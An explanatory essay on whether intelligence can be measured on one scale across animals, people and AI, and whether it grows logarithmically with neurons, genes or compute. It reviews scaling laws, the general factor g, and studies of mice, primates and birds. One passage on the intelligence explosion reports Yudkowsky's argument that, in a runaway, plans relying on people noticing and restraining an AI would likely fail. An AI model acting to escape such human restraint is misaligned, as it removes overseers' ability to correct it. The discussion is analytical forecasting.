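# Can intelligence be measured on one scale across species, and does it grow only with the logarithm of what produces it?

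## The question and the ideas it needs

When comparing a crow, a person and a computer program, intelligence means the ability to solve problems over a wide range of tasks. Writers on the past and future of intelligence often combine two claims. The single-scale claim is that intelligence is one quantity, so animals, people and machines can all be placed on the same scale. The logarithmic claim is that this quantity rises roughly with the logarithm of whatever produces it, such as neurons, genetic variants or computing power. Each equal gain in intelligence would then require multiplying the input by the same factor, and sharp jumps would be unlikely.

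The claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of what produces it assumes that intelligence can be measured on one scale. Suppose that doubling an animal's neurons improves its memory for hidden food but not its ability to imitate a companion. We can't say how much its intelligence grew until we decide how much each ability counts. The scale must also measure how far apart animals are, because a ranking alone can't show how fast intelligence grows. If four animals, each with twice the neurons of the one before, score 10, 20, 30 and 40, intelligence appears to grow with the logarithm of neuron count. If they are scored 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, the ranking is the same, but intelligence appears proportional to neuron count.

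The pairing of these two questions in this form goes back to an exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the future of AI. In *Information theory and FOOM* ("FOOM" is forum slang for an AI that improves itself explosively), Phil Goetz (2009) argued that small additions of genetic information had produced ever more intelligence over the course of evolution. Gwern Branwen, an essayist, replied in 2011 that the evidence from humans suggests logarithmic growth.

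### Correlation, IQ and inputs

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 the paired measurements lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the single-scale claim starts from these positive correlations. Correlations are less useful for testing the logarithmic claim, because they can be high even when the relation is curved. For example, inputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 paired with scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30 have a correlation of 0.96, although the scores follow a logarithmic curve. A high correlation between brain size and test performance would therefore not show whether performance rises in a straight line or logarithmically.

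IQ expresses a person's test result as a position among people of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Someone at 115 has outscored about 84 percent of their age group, and someone at 130 about 98 percent. Because IQ only compares people with other people, it does not count units of intelligence and is not defined for a chimpanzee.

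An input is the underlying thing that changes when intelligence changes. The choice of input can determine the answer. In the LessWrong exchange, a commenter objected that an organism depends not only on DNA but also on a womb or shell, a diet, an upbringing and a culture. Goetz agreed that such information exists but counted what an animal draws from its surroundings as part of the output. He wanted the function from genetic information to problem-solving ability. Treating schooling and culture as inputs would produce a different curve for the same animals, probably a flatter one for humans, who have far more of both.

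### Four shapes that returns can take

Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less intelligence than the one before. Logarithmic returns are a special case, in which each doubling of the input adds the same amount. The table compares a logarithmic curve that gains 10 points per doubling with three other curves. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that all four curves reach 100 points (to the nearest point) by 1,024 units of input.

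| Input (units) | Logarithm | Power law, exponent 0.1 | Levelling-off curve | Threshold at 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 | 23 | 80 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. If each doubling of the input adds 10 points, going from 1 unit to 1,024 takes ten doublings and adds 100 points. The first 10 points take one additional unit and the last 10 take 512, so the gain per unit falls from 10 points to about a fiftieth of a point. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear increases in the number of moves it can look ahead, and these seem to bring linear increases in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The number of moves grows so slowly because each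 additional move multiplies the number of positions to examine.

In a power law, the output varies with the input raised to a fixed exponent. The column in the table is 100 × (input^0.1 − 1), with the 1 subtracted only so that the scores start at zero. Each unit still adds less than the one before, but each doubling adds a little more than the previous doubling, rising from about 7 points at the start of the table to 13 at the end. After twenty doublings, at roughly a million units, the logarithm would be at 200 and the power law at 300.

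AI researchers usually write the power law for a model's error instead of its ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, gives the form L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α). Here L is the error, C is model size, data or computing power, L∞ is the error that remains however large C gets, and the exponent α is small in many experiments with language models. If α is 0.1, halving the part of the error above L∞ takes 1,024 times the computing power. According to the same work, the exponent differs between experimental regimes, so the law is a local description and not a universal theorem.

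The levelling-off curve in the table has growing returns at first. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 14 points, and each of the next two units adds 15 on average. After that the returns shrink, and all the units beyond the first 8 together add only the last 20 points. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve from this family to the share of problems that language models solve as their training continues. They found it more stable than a power law for that purpose.

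Part of the bend in such curves can come from how performance is scored, because a percentage cannot pass 100. The forum post *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* compares two series of accuracies. Accuracies of 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent seem to show shrinking gains, while 6.25, 12.5, 25 and 50 percent seem to show growing ones. Each step halves the failures in the first series and doubles the successes in the second, and the post counts every step in both as the same improvement, one bit. Another forum post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, describes AI test scores as symmetrical S-curves of about the same width when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, and treats that regularity as support for the logarithmic claim. It is some support, but scores also level off when a test runs out of hard questions, even if the underlying ability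 is still growing.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence itself has an upper limit. In remarks quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than an unbounded quantity like height, and likens increasing it to making a ball rounder. If he is right, a logarithm may fit lower levels of intelligence well but will fail near the limit, because a logarithm keeps rising without bound.

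A threshold curve stays at zero until the input reaches a critical level, then rises at once to its maximum. It is the clearest example of a jump, which is a rise in intelligence far larger than one would expect from the change in input and the earlier trend. In the table, two doublings add nothing and the next adds 100 points. The logarithmic curve also rises a long way between its last two rows, from 30 to 100, but that rise takes seven doublings and exactly matches the earlier trend. To tell whether a wide gap between two minds is a jump, one therefore has to know how far apart their inputs were.

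Every curve in the table except the threshold has a stretch of gradually diminishing returns. Finding that brains, genes or computers yield less and less per unit is therefore evidence against a threshold within the measured range, but hardly any evidence for a logarithm over a power law or a curve about to flatten. Between 1 and 8 units, the logarithm and the power law in the table never differ by more than 7 points, and a slightly larger multiplier on the power law would bring them closer. Ordinary noise in the tests could hide the difference.

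Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two versions of one language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. They used 48,000 mathematics problems for one version and added 5,000 programming problems for the other. Over the first 200 training steps, a logarithm and a levelling-off curve each accounted on average for more than 99 percent of the variation in the scores.

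The researchers then extended the training to 350 steps, which brought the total computing power to nearly twice the amount used for the fits. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithm than the version also trained on programming, whose scores began to flatten and fell below the logarithm's predictions by a growing margin. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas approximate the same underlying process over a limited range. A good fit inside the measured range is therefore weak evidence about scores beyond it, in this case even within a doubling of computing power.

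### Returns on inputs and returns on intelligence

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean that more neurons or computing power add less and less intelligence. It can also mean that more intelligence adds less and less to what its owner achieves, such as discoveries, money or games won. These relations are separate and can have opposite shapes, as they do in Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025). Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He gives no unit for intelligence, so neither claim is easy to check.

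The relation between input and score is independent of the relation between score and the value of the work done. In the table, each doubling of input adds 10 points. If every 10 points also doubles the value, then 1,024 times the input yields 1,024 times the value, so returns don't diminish overall. If every 10 points triples the value, the same input yields about 59,000 times as much. If every 10 points adds only half again, it yields about 58 times as much, and returns do diminish overall. In general, a logarithm followed by an exponential makes a power law, and returns diminish only if its exponent is below 1.

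In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found something like the exponential part of this in AI systems. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability number per model, though they concede that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. They then compared that number with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The capability number tracked the logarithm of task length well, accounting for 85 percent of the variation. By their formula, each additional unit of capability multiplies task length by about 40, so steady gains in the capability number correspond to exponential growth in task length.

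Results also depend on things other than intelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes the term "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the returns to labour or land in economics. For example, more pilots do not help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei applies the idea to biology, where cells take days to grow and trials on people take years. He guesses that very capable AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, but doubts that it could fit 100 years into one. This is a separate question from how much computing power it takes to make the AI more intelligent.

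Goetz discusses both relations in his original post. His observation that science now needs more money, data and people for each discovery is about converting information into knowledge. His claim about evolution is about converting genetic information into a creature that can solve problems. He treats the two conversions as alike, and calls that step the weak point of his argument.

Forecasters of AI care about the shape of these curves because AI systems can work on AI. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Each round's output would become part of the next round's input. Yudkowsky describes what would follow if the returns were logarithmic, a case he calls the "intelligence fizzle" and does not expect. If improvement is counted in doublings of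 work, a million units of work would produce about 20 units of improvement, and adding those 20 to the original million would change almost nothing. He contrasts this with steady growth like that of the world economy, and with a runaway in which each round yields more than the last. After a fizzle, life would go on much as before, perhaps for centuries. He argues that in a runaway, plans that rely on people noticing what an AI is doing and restraining it would probably fail.

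## The general factor within a single species

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in other, largely unrelated subjects. The correlations among his six measures were all positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists have found the same pattern in large sets of mental tests ever since. They use statistics to extract a common dimension from these correlations, called the general factor, or g. It is the best evidence for the single-scale claim among people, because one number can stand for many abilities only if those abilities are correlated.

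### Extracting a factor from correlations

The table below gives invented correlations between four tests taken by the same large group of people.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Jigsaws | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jigsaws | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mazes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The researcher first rescales each test so that its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1, which makes the total variance 4. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased just by using larger weights. Every row of this table adds up to 2.2, so the variance is greatest when each weight is one half. It is then a quarter of the sum of all sixteen entries, or 8.8 ÷ 4 = 2.2. The first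 factor accounts for 2.2 of the total variance of 4, or 55 percent. The other three factors account for 25, 15 and 5 percent.

This procedure is called principal component analysis, and most animal studies use it. Factor analysis in the strict sense first sets aside the variance unique to each test.

The share of variance explained by the first factor depends on the number of tests and how strongly they correlate. If k tests all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. At a correlation of 0.4, four tests give 55 percent and twenty tests give 43 percent. Even four unrelated tests would give 25 percent, because each supplies a quarter of the variance. Animal researchers mostly use short batteries, so their percentages make the correlations between tests look stronger than they are.

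A large first factor also doesn't prove that there is a single cause. If one cause, plus luck and skills specific to each test, produced all the scores in the table, each correlation would be the product of two numbers, one for how strongly each test depends on the cause. Splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations would then give the same result for every split. In the table the three possible splits give 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, so the scores depend on at least one more factor. Spearman devised this check, and other psychologists found real data that failed it. He reluctantly came to accept narrower factors alongside g, and most current models include both.

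Researchers can also "rotate" factors, dividing the same variance among them differently so that each test depends mainly on one factor. Rotating the first two factors in the table changes their shares of the variance from 55 and 25 percent to 40 and 40, with one factor mostly for words and the other mostly for shapes. The correlations stay the same, but the general factor no longer appears in the results.

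### Why people's scores go together

The average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that the general factor, g, explains around 40 percent of the variance. They also cite evidence that g predicts school results, job performance and even survival better than specific abilities do on their own. Hardly anyone disputes the correlations, but psychologists have argued for a century about what produces them.

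Spearman's explanation was a single shared cause, which he pictured as a mental energy available to every part of the brain. People with more of it would do better at everything.

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of his, showed that the same correlations could arise without any such cause. He supposed that the mind has many small independent processes and that each test draws on some of them. If there are 1,000 processes and each test uses a random 500, any two tests will share about 250, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Four such tests would yield a first factor with 62.5 percent of the variance, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it. In a reply printed with the review by Burkart and colleagues, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway defend a similar modern theory. They think that many tests draw on the same processes of attention and control, while other processes serve only one kind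 of test. In their view, g results from the correlations rather than causing them, much as a person's socioeconomic status results from income and education.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities are independent in early childhood and then help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary follows arithmetic lessons more easily, and practicing arithmetic may help with other kinds of reasoning. By adulthood the abilities correlate, even though they had no common source.

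Training experiments ought to help decide between these accounts. If g reflects one core ability, training that ability should improve performance on very different tests. Ruben Arslan and colleagues, also replying to Burkart and colleagues, point out that research on people has not established such wide benefits. That is weak evidence against a single core ability that can be trained, but it doesn't rule out one that training can't change. Genetic studies have found that many of the same variants affect different abilities, so the correlations are more than an accident of testing, but the variants could act on one core ability or on many processes that several tests share.

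The single-scale claim is much stronger if Spearman was right that people differ in one underlying quantity, because one could then hope to plot that quantity against neurons or genes. If Thomson or the mutualists are right, g is still a useful summary and predicts how people do in life, but it is more like an average that depends on which tests are included.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

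In 1927 Spearman proposed that tests correlate less strongly among abler people. This is known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and it implies that people with high g have more uneven profiles, with one person strong in mathematics and another in language. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* gives an example from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers split the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analyzed each group's scores on seven other tests. The first factor accounted for 36.2 percent of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6 percent among the low scorers. By the formula above, those shares correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.26 and 0.34.

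The effect is small and doesn't always appear. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, confirmed the general tendency, but only a little over half of the studies in it directly supported the law. Critics have also objected that the meta-analysis left out recent studies that used newer statistical methods. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first factor was larger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, and mainly among girls.

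Factors other than ability might explain even a reliable difference. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test-takers whose scores were lowered by a disturbance such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language of the test. Someone who is ill does worse on every test and so tends to be in the low-scoring group. The shared drop in scores raises the correlations in that group, so the law seems to hold even though the abilities themselves don't follow that pattern.

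Despite its name, the law describes how strongly test scores correlate among people at different levels of ability, not how much ability grows with an input such as neurons or computing power. If each doubling of neurons added ten points to every test, returns would be logarithmic, yet the tests could correlate equally strongly at every level of ability. Ability could also rise in direct proportion to neurons while the ablest people had the most uneven scores across tests.

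One modern test of the law looks more like a curve of returns. Researchers add the square of g to the equation that predicts each test score, as *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* explains, and a negative coefficient on that term means that extra g raises the score less among people who already have a lot. But the horizontal axis is still g, estimated from the same tests, rather than whatever physically produces it. A test with too few hard questions could also produce a negative coefficient.

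### Mice, apes, dogs and birds

Researchers look for g in animals as they do in people, by giving many members of one species several tasks. The most extensive work is on mice. A standard battery has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, finding the way through a maze, telling odours apart and navigating in water. In the mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues review, the first factor usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance.

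That share looks close to the human one, but these studies used few tests, which raises the share. In the largest, with 241 mice and five tasks, the general factor explained 38 percent of the variance. This implies an average correlation between tasks of no more than about 0.23, half the human figure. Five tests that correlated as strongly as human tests do would have given 56 to 60 percent.

There is better evidence that the mouse factor reflects learning ability rather than liveliness or calm. In one experiment, researchers tested 43 mice on the battery and on 21 other measures, including exploration, balance, grip strength and reaction to stress. The factor was largely unrelated to physical fitness, general activity and fear. More exploratory mice scored higher, but anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their learning. In a later experiment, the factor predicted how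 well mice inferred the meaning of an unfamiliar item by ruling out the alternatives. Training working memory also raised the factor, mostly by improving attention. This could be because attention is part of a core ability, or because it is one process that many tasks happen to share.

Burkart and colleagues conclude that general intelligence is probably not unique to humans, though they want more proof that the statistical factor in animals, especially primates, amounts to an ability to reason and solve new problems. Several researchers who replied to them think even this goes too far. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and reject using it to infer how minds work or evolved. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch expect a general factor in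 most species, including those whose minds are bundles of specialised abilities, because harmful mutations often damage several parts of a brain at once. Animals with many such mutations would therefore do worse on all tasks than animals with few.

This last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because it means that finding g in another species would tell us little about whether its members have a general ability to solve problems. Charles Locurto, who had run some of the mouse studies, raised the more practical objection that human g predicts how people fare outside the testing room, but nobody had shown the same for g in animals. Studies of wild animals have begun to look for such evidence. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* is one example, although success at particular tasks could matter for survival without any general factor.

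In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) averaged 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals instead of extracting factors. The average was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. At that average, an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in another, compared with 20 to 25 percent for people. Yet five tasks that all correlated with one another at 0.185 would still produce a first factor with 35 percent of the variance, so the weak average is compatible with the mouse percentages.

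Part of the gap between animals and people may come from the tests. Psychologists have had a century to refine human tests, and according to Ludwig Huber, another of the critics, they often kept a task only if it correlated with the rest. Animal tasks are noisier. If animals repeated each task and their two scores correlated at only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 between two abilities would show up as 0.185. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, pheasants learned several versions of much the same colour task, and most of their scores on the different versions were only weakly related, which suggests that noise on this scale is realistic. Weak correlations between different tasks therefore can't show that the underlying abilities are separate.

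Two studies of chimpanzees used nearly the same tasks, but only one reported a general factor. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 physical and social tasks. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, one spatial and one mixed, and three in the children, with no general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 tasks from the same battery to 99 chimpanzees and reported a general factor. They estimated its heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that is associated with genetic differences, at about 53 percent. The results held up when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later.

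Burkart and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to method. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains in advance and tested how well those groupings fitted, while Hopkins's team derived the factors from the correlations. Rotation also matters, because Hopkins's own results seemed to show no general factor when rotated but showed one when unrotated, as in the invented table. I give the positive result somewhat more weight, because it survived a retest and because Herrmann's analysis also failed to find g in human children. The, second reason is limited, though, because the children were toddlers and the battery included social tasks, which human intelligence tests usually leave out. Neither study rules out chimpanzees having a weak general factor and some strong narrower ones.

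Researchers have paid less attention to other primates. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) found a general factor across 11 tasks in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, but they tested only 22 animals. Some bird studies are even smaller, including one that reported a first factor accounting for 44 percent of the variance in 11 bowerbirds. In a sample of 11, two unrelated tasks can easily correlate at 0.3 in either direction by chance, and the first factor includes these chance correlations.

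More recently, researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor above several narrower abilities in dogs. The researchers checked how reliable their measures were. They also checked whether the factor correlates with curiosity about new things, which accompanies faster learning in various species. They describe the factor as "only a statistical construct" until further tests show what it means. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, also found signs of a general structure. They chose pigeons because researchers often give pigeons, people and other primates similar tasks, and because much is known about which parts of the pigeon brain those tasks involve.

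However, similar tasks may not measure the same ability in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* points out that animals may rely more on learned associations where people look for a rule. The general factors found in pigeons and in people could therefore reflect different abilities, even if each explained the same share of the variance.

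### Individuals and species averages

The general factor, g, describes how the members of a group differ from one another. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g is a property of the population and doesn't measure how general an individual's abilities are. If every member of a species were equally brilliant at everything, their scores would not vary, and there would be no g to extract.

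For the same reason, a factor within a species neither implies nor rules out a factor across species averages. In the invented example below, three animals from each of three species take a memory test and a puzzle test. Each pair gives the memory score, then the puzzle score.

| | Species A | Species B | Species C | Correlation within each species | Correlation of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
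| First case | 38, 58; 40, 60; 42, 62 | 48, 48; 50, 50; 52, 52 | 58, 38; 60, 40; 62, 42 | 1 | −1 |
| Second case | 38, 42; 40, 40; 42, 38 | 48, 52; 50, 50; 52, 48 | 58, 62; 60, 60; 62, 58 | −1 | 1 |

In the first case, the animal with the best memory in each species is also the best at puzzles. But the species with better memories are worse at puzzles on average: one scores 40 on memory and 60 on puzzles, another 50 on both, and the third 60 on memory and 40 on puzzles. No single ranking of species fits both tests. In the second case, animals with better memories are worse at puzzles than others of their species, but species C beats B and B beats A on both tests. Pooling all nine animals would mostly show the pattern in the species averages, with correlations of −0.92 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

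Real species are unlikely to be this tidy, but the patterns within and between species can easily have different causes. Arden and Zietsch note that harmful mutations, which vary from mouse to mouse, might explain a general factor among mice but could not explain one among species. Differences between species might come from brain size, or from how well the tests suit each species' senses and way of life.

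## Ranking species by their performance on shared tests

Species can share one scale only if those that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Checking this requires many species and many tasks, and most laboratories have few of either, so researchers have mostly pooled existing results. They have concentrated on primates because most rely on sight and have skilled hands, so one test can suit many species.

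### Laboratory tests of primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) collected experiments in which different primates worked on the same problem for a reward. They compared genera, the groups just above species, so all macaques counted together. The experiments covered 24 genera and 30 procedures of nine kinds. Some required the animal to work food off a bent wire or find the one string tied to food. Others required it to pick the odd one out of three objects or remember where an experimenter had hidden something.

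In one memory experiment, two chimpanzees and two macaques watched an experimenter put food in one container from each of eight pairs. The chimpanzees later chose correctly 87 percent of the time and the macaques 61 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Chimpanzees ranked above macaques on that procedure. The analysis used only the ranks, so a small difference in scores counted as much as a large one.

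The researchers treated each genus's performance on a procedure as a sum of three parts:

performance = general ability of the genus + its advantage or handicap on that kind of task + chance

No genus had a middle term that differed reliably from zero. Lemurs, for example, would have had a large middle term for spatial tasks if they were good at spatial problems and poor at everything else. A ranking by general ability alone matched 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, or 85 percent, and adding the middle term did not change that number.

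The great apes (chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans) outperformed gibbons, monkeys and prosimians, which include lemurs and lorises. The differences among the other groups were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The data therefore support a lead for the great apes much better than they support a full ranking of genera.

The 85 percent figure also makes the ranking look more accurate than it is, because the ranking was derived from the same 229 comparisons. Individual tasks could rank the same animals very differently. Five genera took both a bent-wire test and an odd-one-out test, in experiments by overlapping teams. From best to worst, the order on the bent-wire test was macaques, guenons, woolly monkeys, capuchins and lemurs. On the odd-one-out test it was woolly monkeys, capuchins, macaques, lemurs and guenons. The two orders agree on five of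 the ten possible pairs, as expected by chance. There were only two guenons, so their fall from second place to last may reflect two unusual animals.

Deaner and colleagues left out procedures that showed no clear difference between genera. That is reasonable for testing whether differences are consistent across tasks, but it removes evidence that genera are equal. They also concede that the general term need not be one ability. Great apes might have several separate abilities that evolved together, and would then do best on most kinds of task without any general intelligence.

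### Counting reports of clever behaviour

Another approach is to count what animals do outside tests. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates solving problems in new ways, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food. They took reports of deception from an existing compilation. In all, 62 species had at least one report.

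Such counts depend heavily on how much people have studied each species. Suppose that 5 percent of the papers on any species report tool use. A species with 1,000 papers would have about 50 reports. A species with 20 papers would have one on average, and a 36 percent chance of none. Poorly studied species would also have few reports of innovation, deception and everything else, so the five counts would rise and fall together even if all the species were equally intelligent.

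Reader and colleagues therefore worked out how many reports one would expect from the number of papers on a species, and used the difference between the actual and expected counts. All ten correlations between the five corrected counts were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74, and one component accounted for 65 percent of the variance. The pattern held with other measures of research effort and without the great apes. The researchers also removed reports that fitted two categories, such as the invention of a new tool, which would otherwise have raised the correlations automatically. (They kept overlaps involving social learning, on the ground that the learner is not the inventor.)

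These correlations are far higher than those Poirier and colleagues found among individual animals. But the comparison is unfair, because a species' count combines many observations, so much of the noise cancels out.

Closely related species also resemble each other, so they are not fully independent observations. To allow for this, Reader and colleagues compared differences between relatives, testing, for example, whether a species that uses tools more than its close relative also innovates more. The common component then accounted for 53 percent of the variance.

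Apes again had the highest average. The averages for prosimians, American monkeys and the monkeys of Africa and Asia did not differ reliably. High scores seem to have evolved separately in apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins, which are American monkeys only distantly related to apes. The ranking therefore does not simply follow how closely each species is related to humans.

The counts also agreed moderately with the laboratory ranking by Deaner and colleagues. Across 18 kinds of primate the correlation was 0.6, so each measure accounted for 36 percent of the variation in the other. Allowing for shared ancestry reduced this to 23 percent. This is some of the best evidence for a common ranking of primates, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Fear of the apparatus can affect an animal's laboratory score and a shortage of field studies can affect the counts, but neither problem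 affects both measures.

But the number of papers on a species doesn't show what the researchers were looking for. A researcher who expects cleverness from chimpanzees may write up an incident that a lemur researcher would ignore. Leaving out the great apes removes part of this bias, but capuchins also have a reputation for cleverness. Tool use is an especially lopsided measure. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins supplied 96 percent of the recorded cases in an earlier set of primate counts, so tool use separates a few genera from the rest and hardly ranks the others.

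Field counts also miss abilities that animals have no reason to use. Rooks, members of the crow family, use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, so they would score zero on a field count of tool use.

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, reanalysed counts for 69 primate species and found that a common factor across species, which they call G, accounted for 62 percent of the variance. This is mostly not new evidence, because four of their five measures came from the counts by Reader and colleagues. They also kept the reports that fitted two categories, which builds some of the correlation into the data, although they may be right that a general ability would produce such overlap. The reanalysis does add a check on method, because the common factor also appeared under other statistical procedures,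 and a similar analysis of the laboratory data from Deaner and colleagues gave a factor that accounted for 60 percent of the variance.

Fernandes and colleagues' main new claim is that species differ most on the abilities most closely tied to the common factor. The correlation was 0.985, but it rests on only five points, one for each ability. They calculated significance as if there were 69 points, one for each species. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The 0.985 is still significant by that standard, but the correlation of 0.81 they found between an ability's tie to the factor and its speed of evolution across all primates is not.

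Even the 0.985 may have a less interesting explanation. If people seldom report a behaviour, most species will score close to zero on it, so the differences between species will be small and noise will weaken its correlation with everything else. Deception had both the smallest differences and the weakest correlation with the factor, which fits this explanation.

### The case that species do not differ

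The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, from fish to apes, and that scientists should assume there is none until someone does. Species perform differently on tests, but an animal can fail because it sees the objects poorly, doesn't want the reward enough or can't make the required movement. Macphail made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to language.

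In *If a Lion Could Talk*, the science writer Stephen Budiansky similarly compares many cross-species tests to giving a blind person a written IQ test. Gwern Branwen quoted the passage in the discussion of *Information theory and FOOM*. Budiansky's example is the "learning set", a standard test of whether an animal learns a rule or just a series of separate answers.

The experimenter presents two objects, one with food under it, and after a few trials replaces them with a new pair. On the first trial with each pair the animal can only guess. On the second it can be right every time if it has learned to choose the same object again if it had food and otherwise switch. Monkeys got better at this over a series of visual problems, while rats learned the individual problems but did not improve from one to the next. When experimenters used smells instead, rats improved rapidly across problems.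 The invented scores below, which are percentages of correct choices on the second trial, show how switching from visual problems to smells can change a ranking.

| | Objects that differ in appearance | Objects that differ in smell |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 85 | 60 |
| Rats | 55 | 85 |

The rule is the same in both columns, but monkeys lead by 30 points with visual objects and rats lead by 25 with smells. More tests don't help if most of them favour the same species. Three visual versions and one smell version would give the monkeys an average of about 79 and the rats about 63.

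A similar problem arose in the primate data, this time because of distraction. Macaques beat all three great apes in a learning-set procedure that presented objects inside clear plastic bins. Later work showed that these bins badly distracted some species. A researcher with only that experiment would have ranked macaques above apes.

One way to deal with such problems is to leave out animals that don't try. Deaner and colleagues left out the squirrel monkeys in the bent-wire test because most of them never attempted it. Another is to compare animals that have had similar amounts of practice. An earlier review had cited black lemurs as equal to most monkeys and apes on learning sets, but the lemurs had generally had five to fifteen times as many trials per problem.

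A better method starts with a version of the test that every animal can do and then makes only the mental part harder. In memory tests, the animals first choose with no delay, which shows that they can see the containers, want the food and can uncover it. The experimenter then lengthens the delay. In experiments from 1932, macaques still chose better than chance after 120 seconds, but capuchins did so only up to 15 seconds. Poor eyesight or clumsy hands can't easily explain a gap that appears only as the delay grows. Boredom might, since a restless animal could lose interest while it waits.

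In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a more general method, varying the suspected cause. If a fish fails a test when hungry, researchers can test it again when it is less hungry and with different rewards. If it fails in all these conditions, hunger and reward are unlikely to be the reason. But Macphail's supporters can always suggest another factor that nobody has varied, which makes his hypothesis hard to refute.

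Deaner and colleagues answer Macphail by pointing to the breadth of their data. A flaw in one apparatus might favour apes, but unrelated flaws in nine kinds of task are unlikely to keep favouring them. This argument is less convincing against a bias that all the tasks share, and every test in their collection required vision. They reply that macaques see almost exactly as well as great apes and still did worse on most procedures. That reply is strong for apes and macaques but weaker for prosimians, whose sight is less sharp. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether prosimians would beat monkeys and apes on learning sets that used smells.

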